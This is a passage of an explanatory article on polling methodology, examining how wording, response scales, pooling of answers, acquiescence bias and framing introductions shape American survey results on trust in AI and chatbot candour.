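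In a 2019 study, several years before ChatGPT, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe isolated the effect of a name by randomly assigning each of 2,000 Americans one of four terms: "artificial intelligence (AI)", "automation", "machine learning" or "robotics". They showed everyone the same ten technologies and asked which ones used AI, automation, machine learning or robotics, depending on the assigned term. The table gives some of the results from *Appendix B*, which the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) published with the study.

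| Technology | AI | Automation | Machine learning | Robotics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual assistants | 63% | 67% | 59% | 45% |
| Google Search | 36% | 52% | 45% | 22% |
| Film and book recommendations | 28% | 45% | 38% | 18% |
| Google Translate | 29% | 45% | 33% | 20% |
| Driverless cars and trucks | 56% | 68% | 53% | 60% |
| Social robots | 64% | 64% | 59% | 62% |
| Industrial robots | 40% | 65% | 37% | 68% |

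The share of people who thought Google Search used "automation" was 16.5 points higher than the share who thought it used "AI", a gap over five times the standard error before weighting. At the time, people associated "AI" more with talking robots and assistants than with software that retrieves or translates text. GovAI's *Appendix C* reports that the choice of term made a significant difference for nine of the ten technologies, all except social robots. Zhang and Dafoe ran ten tests, so they required each result to pass a threshold ten times stricter than usual.

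Some of the low percentages reflect carelessness. Almost a third of the people asked about "robotics" failed to tick "industrial robots", and GovAI found that such omissions were associated with unusual completion times, a sign of inattention. Random assignment should have spread careless people evenly across the four terms, so the differences between the columns are still meaningful even if the percentages are too low.

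Zhang and Dafoe found no detectable difference between names when they asked for a judgement instead of a classification. They randomly assigned people to read that "AI", "robots" or "AI and robots" require careful management, and 81% to 84% agreed, depending on the version. The name may not have mattered because hardly anyone opposes careful management of a powerful technology.

Langer and colleagues found larger effects on judgements in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (2021), another study from before ChatGPT. They described software that makes decisions about people and randomly varied what they called it, testing ten terms with 397 people and six with 622. The term changed how people saw the system's properties, how much they trusted it and how fair they thought it was. For software that evaluates employees' work, trust averaged 2.48 on a scale from 1 to 7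 when the researchers called it AI and 3.67 when they called it a statistical model. But the term had no detectable effect when people compared the systems with humans.

Critics have long complained that saying AI "thinks" or "decides" misleads the public. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of such language on Americans recruited through the online platform Prolific between January and May 2026. Most participants read seven or eight pages about either large language models or recommendation systems, written in either human-like or neutral language. For example, the human-like version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the neutral version referred to "the mechanisms behind them". A smaller group read articles warning of catastrophe. After excluding people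 who failed a reading test, the researchers had 815 responses.

Hou and colleagues compared each person's views before and after reading, and found evidence that human-like language had either no immediate effect or a small one. The alarming articles did shift people's views substantially, so the questionnaire could detect a change. They also cite two earlier experiments, from 2024 and 2025, that found no overall effect of human-like or trust-related language on judgements of AI products.

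These results are compatible with Langer's. Hou and colleagues kept the system recognisable in both versions, whereas Langer and colleagues changed its name, which may have changed what people thought they were judging. People picture different machines when they read "statistical model" and "AI", but "thinks" adds little to what they have already read about a chatbot. Neither experiment settles how such wording would affect answers in a poll on candour. Hou and colleagues asked about responsibility for harm, loss of control, jobs, safety testing and AI's overall impact, but not whether people believe what a chatbot tells them.

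### What people think a chatbot is doing

Even when a question specifies chatbots, respondents can have different ideas about how they work. *How do people think AI works?* (Mishra, 2026) analyses public data from an August 2025 survey of 2,301 American adults by the Searchlight Institute, a US think tank, and Tavern Research. Most respondents (86%) knew that chatbots write and answer questions in text. But when asked what a chatbot does when it responds, 45% said it looks up the exact answer in a database, 28% that it guesses which words should come next from patterns it has learned, 21% that it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% that a human in the background writes each answer.

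Someone who thinks a chatbot looks up its answers in a database has good reason to expect it to admit when it doesn't know. If a library catalogue has no entry for a book, a search finds nothing. If chatbots worked the same way, every answer would come from an entry in the database, so a reply without a warning would be reassuring. Any errors would be the fault of whoever entered the data. A respondent with this picture could sincerely call chatbots honest about their limits without ever having seen one admit a limit.

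People who think a chatbot guesses the next word would expect false answers to sound as fluent as true ones, so they wouldn't take a missing warning as a sign that an answer is true. They might well say that chatbots are not honest about their limits, even after having the same experiences with the same chatbot as other respondents. Their description is the most accurate of the four, but many chatbots now also search the web and write from what they find, so people who say "it looks things up" are partly right.

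For the 21% who think the answers are scripted, an admission of ignorance is a line that a company decided to include, and a question about the chatbot's honesty is a question about the company. The 6% who imagine a human writer understand "honest" in its ordinary sense.

It isn't clear how much these beliefs affect poll answers. Mishra plausibly suggests that the database belief leads people to trust chatbots too much, but doesn't compare trust between people with different beliefs. The beliefs also vary too little with use to explain one of the largest known differences in trust. In NORC's poll, daily users were four times as likely as people who never use AI to trust its information. But in the Searchlight survey, 44% of regular users chose the database and 27% chose next-word guessing, almost exactly the same as in the whole sample.

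The Searchlight pollsters also asked what it means for AI to hallucinate. Of the respondents, 51% chose the right meaning, 21% thought the AI "creates images in its mind", and 18% thought too many questions had overwhelmed it. Hou and colleagues mention a critic's objection that the word suggests a model has experiences and perceives things, which is how the 21% understood it.

Even 51% probably overstates how many people knew the term. The answers about how chatbots respond add up to 100% without any "don't know", so people who didn't know presumably had to guess. If the hallucination question also had four options, the three wrong ones drew an average of about 16% each. If guessers chose the right option as often as the average wrong one, about 16 of the 51 points would be lucky guesses, and only about 35% of adults would have known the answer.

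Mishra's conclusion that half the public doesn't know AI can make things up rests on a question that tested vocabulary. People can know that chatbots invent facts without knowing the technical word for it. Users did slightly worse on the question than non-users (49% against 52%), although they have had more chances to see a chatbot get something wrong. To find out how often people encounter hallucinations, pollsters would do better to ask about "false information presented as fact".

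People's own descriptions of AI are more varied than a list of four options. Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (*From tools to thieves*, 2025) asked Americans on Prolific to complete the sentence "AI is like…" and collected 11,790 usable metaphors between May 2023 and August 2024. They sorted most of these into 20 types using software and their own judgement. The most common were a tool (10%), a brain (10%), a search engine (9%), an assistant (8%) and a robot (8%). Rarer ones included a genie, a child, a teacher, a friend, a god and a thief. One participant compared AI to an uncle who is right half the time and has a lot to say, which covers both accuracy and candour.

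Search engines and libraries, the metaphors closest to looking something up, made up 14% of the total, far below the 45% who chose the database in the Searchlight survey. The studies differ in date, sample and task, but part of the gap may arise because many people have no theory of how chatbots work until a pollster offers them a plausible one.

Cheng and colleagues also scored each metaphor for warmth, competence and likeness to a human. For human likeness, they used a language model to estimate whether "he" or "she" would replace "AI" more naturally than "it". "AI is a teacher" counts as human-like because "He is a teacher" is more natural than "It is a teacher". Over the period, the share of human-like metaphors rose by 34% and average warmth by 41%, while average competence fell by 8%. Comparisons to teachers, friends and assistants became more common, and comparisons to computers and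 search engines became less common.

People who chose warmer and more competent metaphors trusted AI more. Those who chose "brain" or "god" tended to trust it more and those who chose "thief" less, although only 57 people chose "thief". These relationships were modest. Age, gender, race and use of AI tools explained 12% of the variation in trust, the type of metaphor explained another 3%, and the scores for warmth, competence and human likeness a further 6%. Cheng and colleagues caution that they can't tell from their data whether a metaphor changes trust or trust shapes the choice of metaphor. Everyone answered the trust questions after producing a metaphor, so writing "AI is like a thief" may have affected their answers.

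If metaphors influence answers, a shift from "search engine" to "friend" could change the meaning of a question about honesty. A search engine is honest if its results are real. People expect more of a friend, including a warning when the friend doesn't know enough to answer.

### Definitions that pollsters supply

Pollsters can try to give everyone the same picture of AI by defining it before they ask about it. Zhang and Dafoe described AI to respondents as computers doing work that normally takes human intelligence, without explicit instructions from people. They then listed five current uses, drawn at random for each person from a set of 14 that included blocking spam, diagnosing skin cancer and predicting what people will buy, so no single example could sway the whole sample. After reading this, 41% supported developing AI and 22% opposed it. None of the 14 examples was a chatbot that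 answers questions, so a pollster who reused the definition today would steer people away from the product that now comes to mind first.

Pollsters can instead explain AI within each question. In February 2026 Pew Research Center told people with a doorbell that some doorbells use AI to recognise a person or package and send an alert, and named two brands. It then asked whether theirs used AI, and 27% said yes. This approach avoids having to define AI in general, and a pollster could ask about candour in the same way, by first describing a chatbot that replies to a typed question.

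When a poll's definition of AI goes out of date, changing it can make new results hard to compare with earlier ones. Until 2025, Pew explained that AI "is designed to learn tasks that humans typically do", such as recognising speech or pictures, before asking how much people had heard or read about it. In 2026 Pew dropped the explanation. The share answering "a lot" was 26% in December 2022, 33% in summer 2023, 40% in August 2024, 47% in June 2025 and 48% in February 2026.

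Measured awareness seems to level off just as the wording changes. It rose by about 0.7 points a month from December 2022 to June 2025, and at that pace would have reached about 53% by February 2026. Awareness may really have levelled off, since most people who follow the news had already heard a lot about AI. But the old definition may also have raised the earlier figures by reminding people of voice assistants and photo apps, or lowered them by making AI sound more technical than ChatGPT. The published figures aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

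Removing a definition can also affect answers to later questions whose wording stays the same. Pew asks how often people interact with AI, and the share answering "several times a day" or more was 28% in December 2022, 22% in February 2024 and 27% in August 2024. Pew lists no result for the awareness question in February 2024, so respondents that month may not have heard the definition. That might explain the dip, but so might a difference between samples, and the share rose to 36% in February 2026 without the definition.

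Pew also changed its question on chatbot use, from "Have you ever used" in 2024 to "Do you ever use" in 2026. The share of adults saying yes rose from 33% to 49%. The real growth was probably larger than 16 points, because the old wording included people who had tried a chatbot once and given up, and the new wording should exclude most of them.

A pollster that changes a question's wording can protect its trend by asking a random half of the sample the old version that year and the other half the new one. Pew already splits its sample for other purposes. In its February 2026 survey, it asked one half about Claude and the other about Gemini. Had Pew split the two wordings the same way, with about 2,560 people in each half, it could have detected an effect of the missing definition as small as about 3 points.

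## How much trust or how often: the response scale and the headline percentage

NORC asked Americans, "In general, how much do you trust the information provided by AI?" Quinnipiac asked how much of the time they thought they could trust information generated by AI. The two questions are about nearly the same thing, yet NORC's headline figure for trust was 50% and Quinnipiac's was 21%. The most obvious difference between the questions is the response scale, since NORC let people choose among amounts of trust and Quinnipiac among frequencies.

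### Which side "some" falls on

Of NORC's 1,090 respondents, 5% had a lot of trust, 45% some, 31% not much and 19% none at all. Of Quinnipiac University's 1,397 respondents, 3% thought they could trust AI information almost all of the time, 18% most of the time, 49% only some of the time and 27% hardly ever, while 4% gave no answer.

Nearly half of each sample therefore chose the option containing the word "some", but the two pollsters grouped these people differently. NORC added them to the 5% who had a lot of trust and reported that half of adults had some or a lot of trust. Quinnipiac added them to the 27% who answered "hardly ever" and reported that 76% could trust AI only some of the time or hardly ever.

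Adding answers together like this is called pooling, and it affects the published figures more than anything else does. If NORC had counted only "a lot" as trust, its headline would have been 5%. If Quinnipiac had counted "only some of the time" as trust, its headline would have been 70%. NORC's respondents appear more trusting only because the two pollsters treated the middle of the scale differently. Under the same rule, Quinnipiac's figure is higher than NORC's, by 20 points if "some" counts as trust and by 16 points if it doesn't.

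Both pollsters followed the usual practice of offering four options and adding the top two together, but "some" was the second option on NORC's scale and the third on Quinnipiac University's. Quinnipiac also counts "some" as trust when it uses a scale like NORC's. In September 2026, it asked how much trust people had in the leaders of AI companies, added the 21% who had some trust to the 3% who had a lot, and reported that 24% had trust.

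NORC said it combined the people who had a lot of trust with a larger group because there were so few of them. That made sense, since five per cent of its sample is about 55 people, too few to break down by age or education. But the small number doesn't settle whether someone with "some trust" trusts AI. NORC itself described trust as limited, and in its chart title stressed how few people had a lot of it.

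### What "only" adds

Strictly speaking, "some" sets a minimum. Someone who can trust AI nine times out of ten can also trust it some of the time. "Only" adds a maximum and a hint of disappointment. It may also help people on the telephone, who can't see the options, recognize that this one belongs in the lower half of the scale. Quinnipiac used similar wording in other questions in the same poll. The third of four options was "just some" for how much people knew about AI, and "only a little" for how much AI affected their daily lives.

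The word "only" makes Quinnipiac's pooling easier to defend, because people who chose "only some of the time" accepted a mildly negative description of AI. But Quinnipiac's results table labels that answer "Some of the time". A journalist working from the table alone could reasonably count those people as trusting AI to some extent and report that 70% do.

It is hard to predict how answers would change if Quinnipiac dropped "only". Some people who now say "most of the time" might choose the more neutral "some of the time", which would lower the 21%. Some who now say "hardly ever" might also switch to "some of the time", which would raise the 70%. If both happened, the middle group would grow, and the choice of which answers to pool would matter even more.

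### A threshold model

Two response scales can produce different headline percentages from the same opinions. Suppose each person has an estimate of the percentage of AI answers that are right. A scale with four options divides the range from 0 to 100 at three cut points. People whose estimate is above the highest cut point choose the top option, those between the highest and middle cut points choose the second, and so on. If the pollster pools the top two options, the headline is the percentage of people whose estimate is above the middle cut point. Changing the answer options can move that cut point and so change the headline.

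Ten imaginary respondents believe that AI is right 20, 30, 40, 50, 55, 60, 65, 70, 80 and 90% of the time, respectively. If people say they have "some trust" when they think AI is right more than 50% of the time, six of the ten qualify and the headline figure is 60%. "Most of the time" can mean anything over half, but many people probably reserve it for a clearer majority. If they say they can trust AI "most of the time" only when they think it is right more than 66% of the time, three qualify and the headline figure falls to 30%.

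The difference comes from the three people who think AI is right 55, 60 and 65% of the time. They could tell NORC they have some trust and Quinnipiac they can trust AI only some of the time, without contradicting themselves. The size of the effect depends on how many people fall between the two cuts. If five of the ten thought AI was right 20% of the time and the other five thought it was right 90% of the time, both scales would give 50%. For the model to account for the whole gap between the real polls, 29% of adults would have to fall between the two cuts.

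Among other things, the model leaves out that people use different cut points, and that one person may use different ones for different purposes. Someone who thinks AI is right 80% of the time might trust it a lot to settle a pub argument but not much to check a medication dose. The phrase "some trust" lets respondents choose their own standard. "Most of the time" is less flexible, though respondents still have to decide what counts as being able to trust an answer.

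Trust also depends on whether a chatbot warns users about doubtful answers, as well as on how often it is right. Take the two imaginary chatbots from the start, the candid one and the more accurate rival that never gave a warning. A user who knew their records might say that the rival, with 75 right answers out of 100, can be trusted "most of the time" and that the candid one, with 55 unflagged answers to rely on, is a borderline case. Asked how much they trust each chatbot, the same user might choose "a lot" for the candid one, because 96% of its unflagged answers are right, and "not much" for the rival, because nothing shows which 25 answers are wrong. The more accurate chatbot can therefore score higher on a frequency scale, and the more candid one higher on an amount scale.

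Frequency scales also cause a problem when the question is about candour. A chatbot that gives few doubtful answers and flags them all still gives warnings "only some of the time", and a pollster who combined responses as Quinnipiac did would count that against it. The question would have to specify which cases count, for example by asking how often a chatbot says so when it is unsure, though users would still have to guess when a warning was missing.

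### YouGov's "fair amount"

In February 2026, YouGov (2026) asked 1,682 US adult citizens, "How much do you trust artificial intelligence (AI)?" The answers were 7% a great deal, 28% a fair amount, 32% not much and 26% not at all, with 7% not sure. YouGov also combined the top two answers and the bottom two, and reported that 35% trust AI and 58% do not.

The table shows what each poll's headline percentage would be if the pollster counted only the top option as trust, the top two or the top three. The pollsters used the figures in the middle column.

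| Poll | Options, from most to least trust | Top option | Top two | Top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NORC, November 2025 | A lot, some, not much, none at all | 5% | 50% | 81% |
| YouGov, February 2026 | A great deal, a fair amount, not much, not at all | 7% | 35% | 67% |
| Quinnipiac, March 2026 | Almost all of the time, most, only some, hardly ever | 3% | 21% | 70% |

The three polls differ by only 4 points in the share choosing the top option and by 14 in the share choosing any of the top three, but by 29 in the share choosing either of the top two. In all three, very few Americans trust AI almost completely, and a large minority, at most about a third, trust it hardly or not at all. Most of the difference is in the middle of the scale, and the usual method of pooling the top two options counts some of the people there and leaves out the rest.

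If the public held the same beliefs in all three polls, the middle column would also rank the standards people applied, with "most of the time" the most demanding, followed by "a fair amount" and then "some". That order is plausible in ordinary English, but the model can fit almost any set of results because each new scale adds cut points that nobody has measured.

The answers in the lower half of YouGov's scale suggest that the wording of the second option doesn't fully explain the difference between the polls. YouGov and NORC both offered "not much" and a version of "none at all". If people were only less willing to choose "a fair amount" than "some", more of YouGov's respondents should have chosen "not much", the next option down. But that option got almost the same share in both polls, 32% and 31%. The bottom option was 7 points higher in YouGov's poll, which is more than chance would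 easily explain, and another 7% were not sure, an answer that does not appear in NORC's results.

One likely reason is that YouGov asked about AI itself, not about information from AI. Someone can believe what a chatbot says about the boiling point of water and still distrust AI because of surveillance or job losses. Results can vary widely with the question even when the scale stays the same. In a later YouGov poll of 1,099 citizens about specific tasks, 23% trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to make ethical decisions, and 32% trusted it that much to make unbiased ones. The sample is another possible reason. YouGov drew respondents from its opt-in panel (Rossell Hayes, Montgomery and Orth, 2026, *Immigration, Trump approval, Epstein, the 2026 election, AI, climate change*), whereas NORC and Quinnipiac used probability samples.

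### Pooling and differences between groups

Quinnipiac's results show that pooling answers can change comparisons of which groups trust AI more, as well as the headline percentage.

Among people with a four-year college degree, 22% thought they could trust AI information most or almost all of the time, compared with 19% of people without one. That 3-point gap is smaller than the poll's margin of error, so education seems to make little difference by this measure. If "only some of the time" also counts as trust, the figures become 80% and 63%, a gap of 17 points. The gap widens because graduates were more likely to say "only some of the time" (58% against 44%) and less likely to say "hardly ever" (19% against 32%).

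The opposite happens with men and women. Under Quinnipiac's grouping of the responses, 24% of men and 17% of women trust AI information. Including "only some of the time" raises the figures to 70% and 69%. Depending on the grouping, the same answers could therefore suggest that trust varies by sex but not education, or by education but not sex.

Which income group looks more trusting depends on how the answers are pooled. On Quinnipiac's pooling, people with household incomes under $50,000 look slightly more trusting than those with $100,000 to $200,000 (18% against 14%), although a gap that small could be chance. On the broader pooling, they look much less trusting (59% against 74%).

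NORC concluded that trust rises with education. In its poll, 61% of graduates had some or a lot of trust, compared with 48% of people with some college education and 41% of those with no more than high school. That pattern barely appears in Quinnipiac's headline figures. NORC also found a difference by sex, with 54% of men and 46% of women having some or a lot of trust.

These breakdowns allow a check on the threshold model. If NORC's "some trust" is easier to meet than "most of the time" but harder than "only some of the time", NORC's figure for each group should lie between Quinnipiac's two. It does for graduates (61%, between 22% and 80%), men (54%, between 24% and 70%) and women (46%, between 17% and 69%). Both of NORC's figures for people without a degree also fall between Quinnipiac's 19% and 63%. This is weak support because the ranges are so wide, but a figure outside them would have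 counted against the model.

### Telephone, timing and earlier questions

The NORC and Quinnipiac polls differ in how they reached people as well as in their scales. Quinnipiac's interviewers telephoned people and read the options aloud, while NORC questioned members of its standing panel, probably mostly online, since AP-NORC completed 98% of its interviews with the same panel online in the summer of 2026. People may be reluctant to tell an interviewer that they rely on a chatbot. They may also be more likely to choose an option they have just heard, and "hardly ever" came last.

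The two samples may also have contained different kinds of people. In Quinnipiac's poll, 27% volunteered that they had never used AI tools, while 38% of NORC's sample had never used AI in their personal lives. The questions don't match exactly, but having fewer non-users should have raised Quinnipiac's trust figure, not lowered it.

Timing also seems an unlikely explanation, since Quinnipiac's result had hardly changed in a year. Other evidence suggests that distrust was falling. In the 2024 AP-NORC and USAFacts poll, about two-thirds of adults were not very or not at all confident in the reliability of information from AI tools, compared with 49% in AP-NORC's 2026 poll.

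Headline percentages can differ widely even between polls that use the same panel. In the same 2026 AP-NORC poll, only 9% were extremely or very confident that AI information is reliable and factual, while in NORC's poll nine months earlier, 50% had some or a lot of trust. Yet the negative shares were almost identical, at 49% not very or not at all confident and 50% with not much trust or none. Most of the remaining 42% in the AP-NORC poll presumably chose a middle option, which AP-NORC did not count as confidence. The questions differed in more than their scales, but both samples came from one panel, so the recruitment method can't explain the 41-point gap.

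The influence of earlier questions is harder to rule out. Before asking about trust, Quinnipiac's interviewers defined AI and asked how much people knew about it, how excited and how concerned they were, and whether it was developing faster than they had expected. Eighty per cent said they were very or somewhat concerned, which may have brought reasons for caution to mind when they were asked about trust.

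A split sample that put NORC's question to one half and Quinnipiac's to the other would show how much of the gap comes from the questions themselves. If the questions account for everything, the top two options should total about 50% in one half and 21% in the other. If they account for nothing, the two totals should be about the same. With 500 people in each half, the standard error of the difference would be

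sqrt(0.50 × 0.50/500 + 0.21 × 0.79/500) = 0.029

or 2.9 points, and perhaps 3.6 after weighting. The experiment could therefore easily distinguish a gap of 29 points from no gap, and could probably distinguish it from a gap of 15.

That result would still reflect several differences between the questions. NORC asked how much people trust AI information, while Quinnipiac asked how often they think they can trust it. To separate the effects of these differences, the pollster would need further versions that changed just the answer options, or just the word "only". Running the experiment both by telephone and online would show whether the interview method matters and whether it affects one scale more than the other.

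To test the threshold model, the pollster could then ask everyone how many out of 100 AI answers they think are right. If the scales only divide the same beliefs at different points, the two halves of the sample should give the same average number. People who answer 60 should often have chosen "some trust" in one half and "only some of the time" in the other. If the averages differ, the first question has changed people's later answers about accuracy, and the scales differ in more than where they divide beliefs.

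### How 86% came to "distrust" AI

In *Why 86% Of Americans Don't Trust What AI Tells Them*, published on a Connecticut radio station's website, Collins (2026) reported that most Americans still don't trust AI. The 86% comes from Talker Research's April 2026 online survey of 1,200 Americans with internet access. WordPress VIP, which sells website publishing software to large organisations, paid for the survey.

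Talker's article opens by saying that more than eight in ten Americans "don't fully trust what AI tells them", then describes the same result as 86% who "are distrustful of AI results". These claims are very different, because the first includes people who trust AI a good deal but not completely.

If every answer below the top option counts as distrust, 95% of respondents distrust AI in NORC's poll, 94% in Quinnipiac's and 86% in YouGov's. The YouGov figure matches Talker's by coincidence.

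However, the 86% probably came from a question about checking sources, not one about trust. WordPress VIP's *Future of the Web 2026* (2026), the sponsor's report on the survey, gives 86% as the share of consumers who "always or sometimes" check the original source after getting an AI summary. In another chapter, WordPress VIP treats this habit as a sign that AI "hasn't fully earned their trust yet". Neither Talker's article nor these chapters include a trust question that produced the same number. Most likely, the share of people who at least sometimes check sources was restated as the share who don't fully trust AI, then as the share who are distrustful, and finally, in the radio station's headline, as the share who don't trust it.

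Even the original figure depends heavily on combining two answers. "Always or sometimes" counts someone who opens every source together with someone who clicks on a link once a month, and WordPress VIP does not say how many people gave each answer. NORC and Quinnipiac published the percentage for every option, so readers can recalculate their totals.

Checking a source is also a poor sign of distrust. People may check because they want more detail, need something to cite, or saw the AI system warn that it wasn't sure. If AI systems became more candid and people responded sensibly, more people would check sources, and a pollster who treated checking as distrust would report that trust had fallen.

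Talker's article draws a similarly unsupported conclusion from another figure. It says 42% of people distrust AI answers specifically when they don't show their sources. According to WordPress VIP, 42% ranked such answers as the least trustworthy content online. Talker Research gives 18% for medical bills, 17% for confusing legal print and 10% for airline fees. The four shares add up to 87%, which is consistent with each person picking one item from a list. Picking the worst item on a list doesn't show how much someone distrusts it, and the 58% who didn't pick AI answers may distrust them too.

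Talker surveyed another 1,000 Americans the same month, including only people who used the AI overviews in Google's search results. In Talker Research's *Executive Summary* (2026), 64% said their trust in AI had increased over the past year and only 8% said it had declined. The question measured change in trust, not its level, so someone who trusts AI more than they did a year ago but still opens a source now and then would fit both the 64% and the 86%.

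## Statements to agree with, and what is said before the question

NORC, Quinnipiac and YouGov each asked people how much or how often they trust AI. Many other pollsters ask whether people agree with a statement about AI. This format is quick and suits almost any subject, but some people tend to agree with a statement regardless of its content, which is called acquiescence. In a poll on whether chatbots admit what they don't know, acquiescence could make the same public appear to believe both that they do and that they don't.

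### Opposite statements for random halves

Suppose a pollster asks a random half of a sample whether they agree that "AI chatbots usually admit it when they don't know something", and 55% do. The other half see the statement "AI chatbots usually don't admit it when they don't know something", and 63% agree. Two journalists who each saw only one of these results would report opposite conclusions about whether most people find chatbots candid.

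The two results can be combined to measure acquiescence. If everybody in the second half either agreed or disagreed, 37% rejected the negative statement and so presumably consider chatbots candid. Without acquiescence, that 37% should match the first half's 55%, apart from chance. Hill and Roberts, in *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions*, propose a simple correction. Let b be the share who really hold the belief and d the number of points that acquiescence adds to agreement. The first version then gives b + d and the second gives b − d, so b is the average of the two results and d is half the difference:

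b = (55 + 37)/2 = 46%

d = (55 − 37)/2 = 9 points

The correction assumes that acquiescence adds as much agreement to a statement as to its opposite. That assumption might not hold here, because respondents who disagree that chatbots "don't admit it" have to work through a double negative.

Hill and Roberts ran this test on 53 questions in six surveys in the US and China, mostly about political facts, rumours and conspiracy theories. On 52 of the 53, more people endorsed a claim when they could do so by agreeing than when they had to reject its opposite. The bias averaged 8.9 points for the 35 questions with the cleanest negations, but some effects were far larger. When asked whether the FBI director had alerted Congress to new emails in October 2016, 64% endorsed the claim by agreeing with it and 22% by rejecting its negation. The wording hardly mattered when Americans were asked whether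 the Chinese government had created the coronavirus as a weapon. Paying people for correct answers to factual questions didn't remove the bias.

There are three traditional explanations for why people tend to agree with poll statements: some have agreeable personalities, some defer to an interviewer of higher status, and some agree because they don't know what else to answer. The last is a form of satisficing, and it is a particular worry for polls about AI's honesty because few people are likely to have thought much about whether chatbots disclose their doubts. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* adds that less educated and less informed people agree more readily, especially when an interviewer is present.

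### The Epoch Times readers' survey

The Epoch Times, a conservative American newspaper, surveyed its readers by email and social media on 6 and 7 May 2026 and received 1,063 responses. According to Pointer, about 60% agreed that they had seen AI give a confident answer that was wrong, and 84% agreed that most people cannot reliably tell when AI-generated information is wrong. The first statement comes close to measuring candour, since a candid chatbot would try not to sound confident when it had little to go on. Both figures, however, come from one-directional statements and a self-selected sample, which are separate faults.

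In thirteen of the reported results, between 60% and 96% of readers agreed with a critical claim about AI or the companies behind it. Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements, raises all thirteen figures, so the results don't independently confirm one another. Some of the claims are also hard to reject. For example, 95% agreed that people can use AI to distort information on a large scale, and one known case would be enough to prove that.

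One statement was favourable to AI, which allows a rough check on acquiescence. About 11% agreed that humans will be able to maintain control over increasingly advanced AI, while 69% disagreed. Anyone who agreed with every statement must be among that 11%, so discounting all such people's answers would lower the 84% to 73% and the 60% to 49% at most. Acquiescence could have had a larger effect if respondents with firm opinions about human control said yes on subjects where they had no opinion, but it still can't account for most of the hostility in this survey.

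The sample is probably the more serious fault. According to AP-NORC's *May 2025 Methodology* (2025), NORC picks households for its panel at random from a list covering about 97% of the US household population. The Epoch Times heard from people who had chosen to follow the newspaper and then to answer. Suppose readers who had seen a confident error were twice as likely to respond as those who hadn't. If 43 of every 100 readers had seen one, they would make up 86 of every 143 respondents, or 60%. On the same assumption about who responds, the 84% would fall to 72%.

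A random sample of adults would still be prone to agree with whatever statements they read. Giving a random half of the readers the opposite statements would measure this tendency, but only among the volunteers who answered.

These faults don't necessarily exaggerate every result. In a survey by Warren and colleagues, four in five regular chatbot users reported false or inaccurate answers in the past month, whereas 60% of Epoch Times readers reported ever seeing a confident error. People who dislike AI may use it less and so have had fewer chances to notice its mistakes.

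### Choosing between two statements

A pollster can instead show everyone two opposing statements and ask which is closer to their view. Choosing one means rejecting the other, so a habit of saying yes favours neither. Pew Research Center recommends this format. When it compared this format with agree-disagree on one of its regular questions about values, the overall result and the differences between people with more and less education both changed a great deal. But a pollster that switches formats can no longer compare its new results directly with its old ones. Pew Research Center (2010) has defended keeping some questions it had concerns about, including agree-disagree items, because their record over time was too valuable to lose.

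Research!America, a group that campaigns for medical research, has used the two-statement format for AI. Research!America's *As AI Becomes Mainstream, Public Opinion Shifts* (2026) reports how many Americans chose each of these views:

- Statement A: AI has "tremendous potential" to bring advances that will improve my life.
- Statement B: AI poses "significant risks" to how well I live, because it could take jobs, erode privacy or lead to the misuse of data.

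Between the first survey and January 2026, the share choosing A fell from about 52% to 43%, while the share choosing B rose from about 33% to 49%. The share who were not sure fell by roughly 7 points, to around 9%.

Acquiescence can't explain these figures, but the format has other problems. The statements aren't opposites, and many people must believe both. Someone who expects AI to cure diseases and to leak their medical records has to decide which matters more. The statements are also uneven, because B names three specific harms and A names no specific benefit. B therefore prompts respondents who had never thought about AI and privacy to consider it just before choosing.

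That imbalance makes the 49% hard to interpret but matters less for the trend, since the wording stayed the same. Research!America attributes the trend to the public learning more about AI, although this question doesn't measure what people have learned. It is also unclear how long the change took, because the article dates the first survey to 2020, before ChatGPT was released, while a note to one of its charts dates it to August 2023, after the release.

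Conflicting statements about candour are easy to write, such as "When AI chatbots don't know something, they usually say so" and "When AI chatbots don't know something, they usually give an answer anyway". Pollsters should randomise the order of the two, because people filling in a questionnaire themselves tend to favour the first option.

### "Serious concerns"

What pollsters tell people before asking a question can also influence the answers. In May 2025, the polling company Rasmussen Reports and the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, published a survey of 1,067 likely voters. The pollsters introduced one question, reproduced in Rasmussen Reports' *Toplines* (2025), by saying that AI will play an ever larger role in the economy and society, and that "this raises serious concerns about how AI might treat people." They then asked whether respondents would support a law requiring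 companies to design AI so that it protects constitutional rights such as freedom of speech. Of the respondents, 48% strongly supported the law, 29% somewhat supported it, 11% opposed it and 12% were not sure.

The introduction presents a serious problem as fact, then offers the law as the solution. Other features of the question also favour a yes. The wording is "Would you support", without "or oppose", and it mentions no cost or objection. The law protects free speech and religious expression, which few American voters would want to be seen opposing. Respondents had also just rated their concern about AI, and 72% had said they were very or somewhat concerned. Every respondent got the same version, so nobody can tell how many of the 77% said yes because of the "serious concerns" sentence, and it could be very few.

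Readers of the headline result could not consider this unless they looked up the question. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the company's article on the survey, gives the 77% and describes the law but leaves out the sentence about serious concerns.

Another question began with the statement that many economists believe AI will eliminate millions of jobs over the next decade. It then asked whether, if that happened, people would support taxing big technology companies to give every American a basic income. Sixty-two per cent said yes. The article includes the condition about lost jobs when it reports this figure, but a Heartland research fellow quoted in it left the condition out and said that voters support a "socialistic" programme.

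Introductions can also lean towards AI. In November 2025, Heartland sponsored a survey of 1,496 likely voters under 40. According to Rasmussen Reports' *Questions* (2025), the survey's first question about AI opened by mentioning "significant advancements" that had led some people to suggest a more influential role for the technology. Rasmussen Reports' *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power* reports that 41% of respondents would support giving an advanced AI system authority over most public policy decisions, and 49% would oppose it. Again, there was no second version for comparison.

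Experiments on other subjects show that added information can change answers a lot. In January 2003, Pew Research Center found that 68% of Americans favoured military action to end Saddam Hussein's rule in Iraq. When the question added that US forces might suffer thousands of casualties, 43% did. The 25-point drop is far larger than the effect of adding "freedom" to the question on speeches against religion. It is also a different kind of effect, because the longer question was about a war with heavier US casualties.

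### Three ways to ask about a pause

YouGov tested an introduction about AI in April 2023, soon after more than 1,000 technology leaders signed an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in developing certain large AI systems. It randomly assigned 1,000 US adult citizens to one of three versions of a question on whether they would support a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development.

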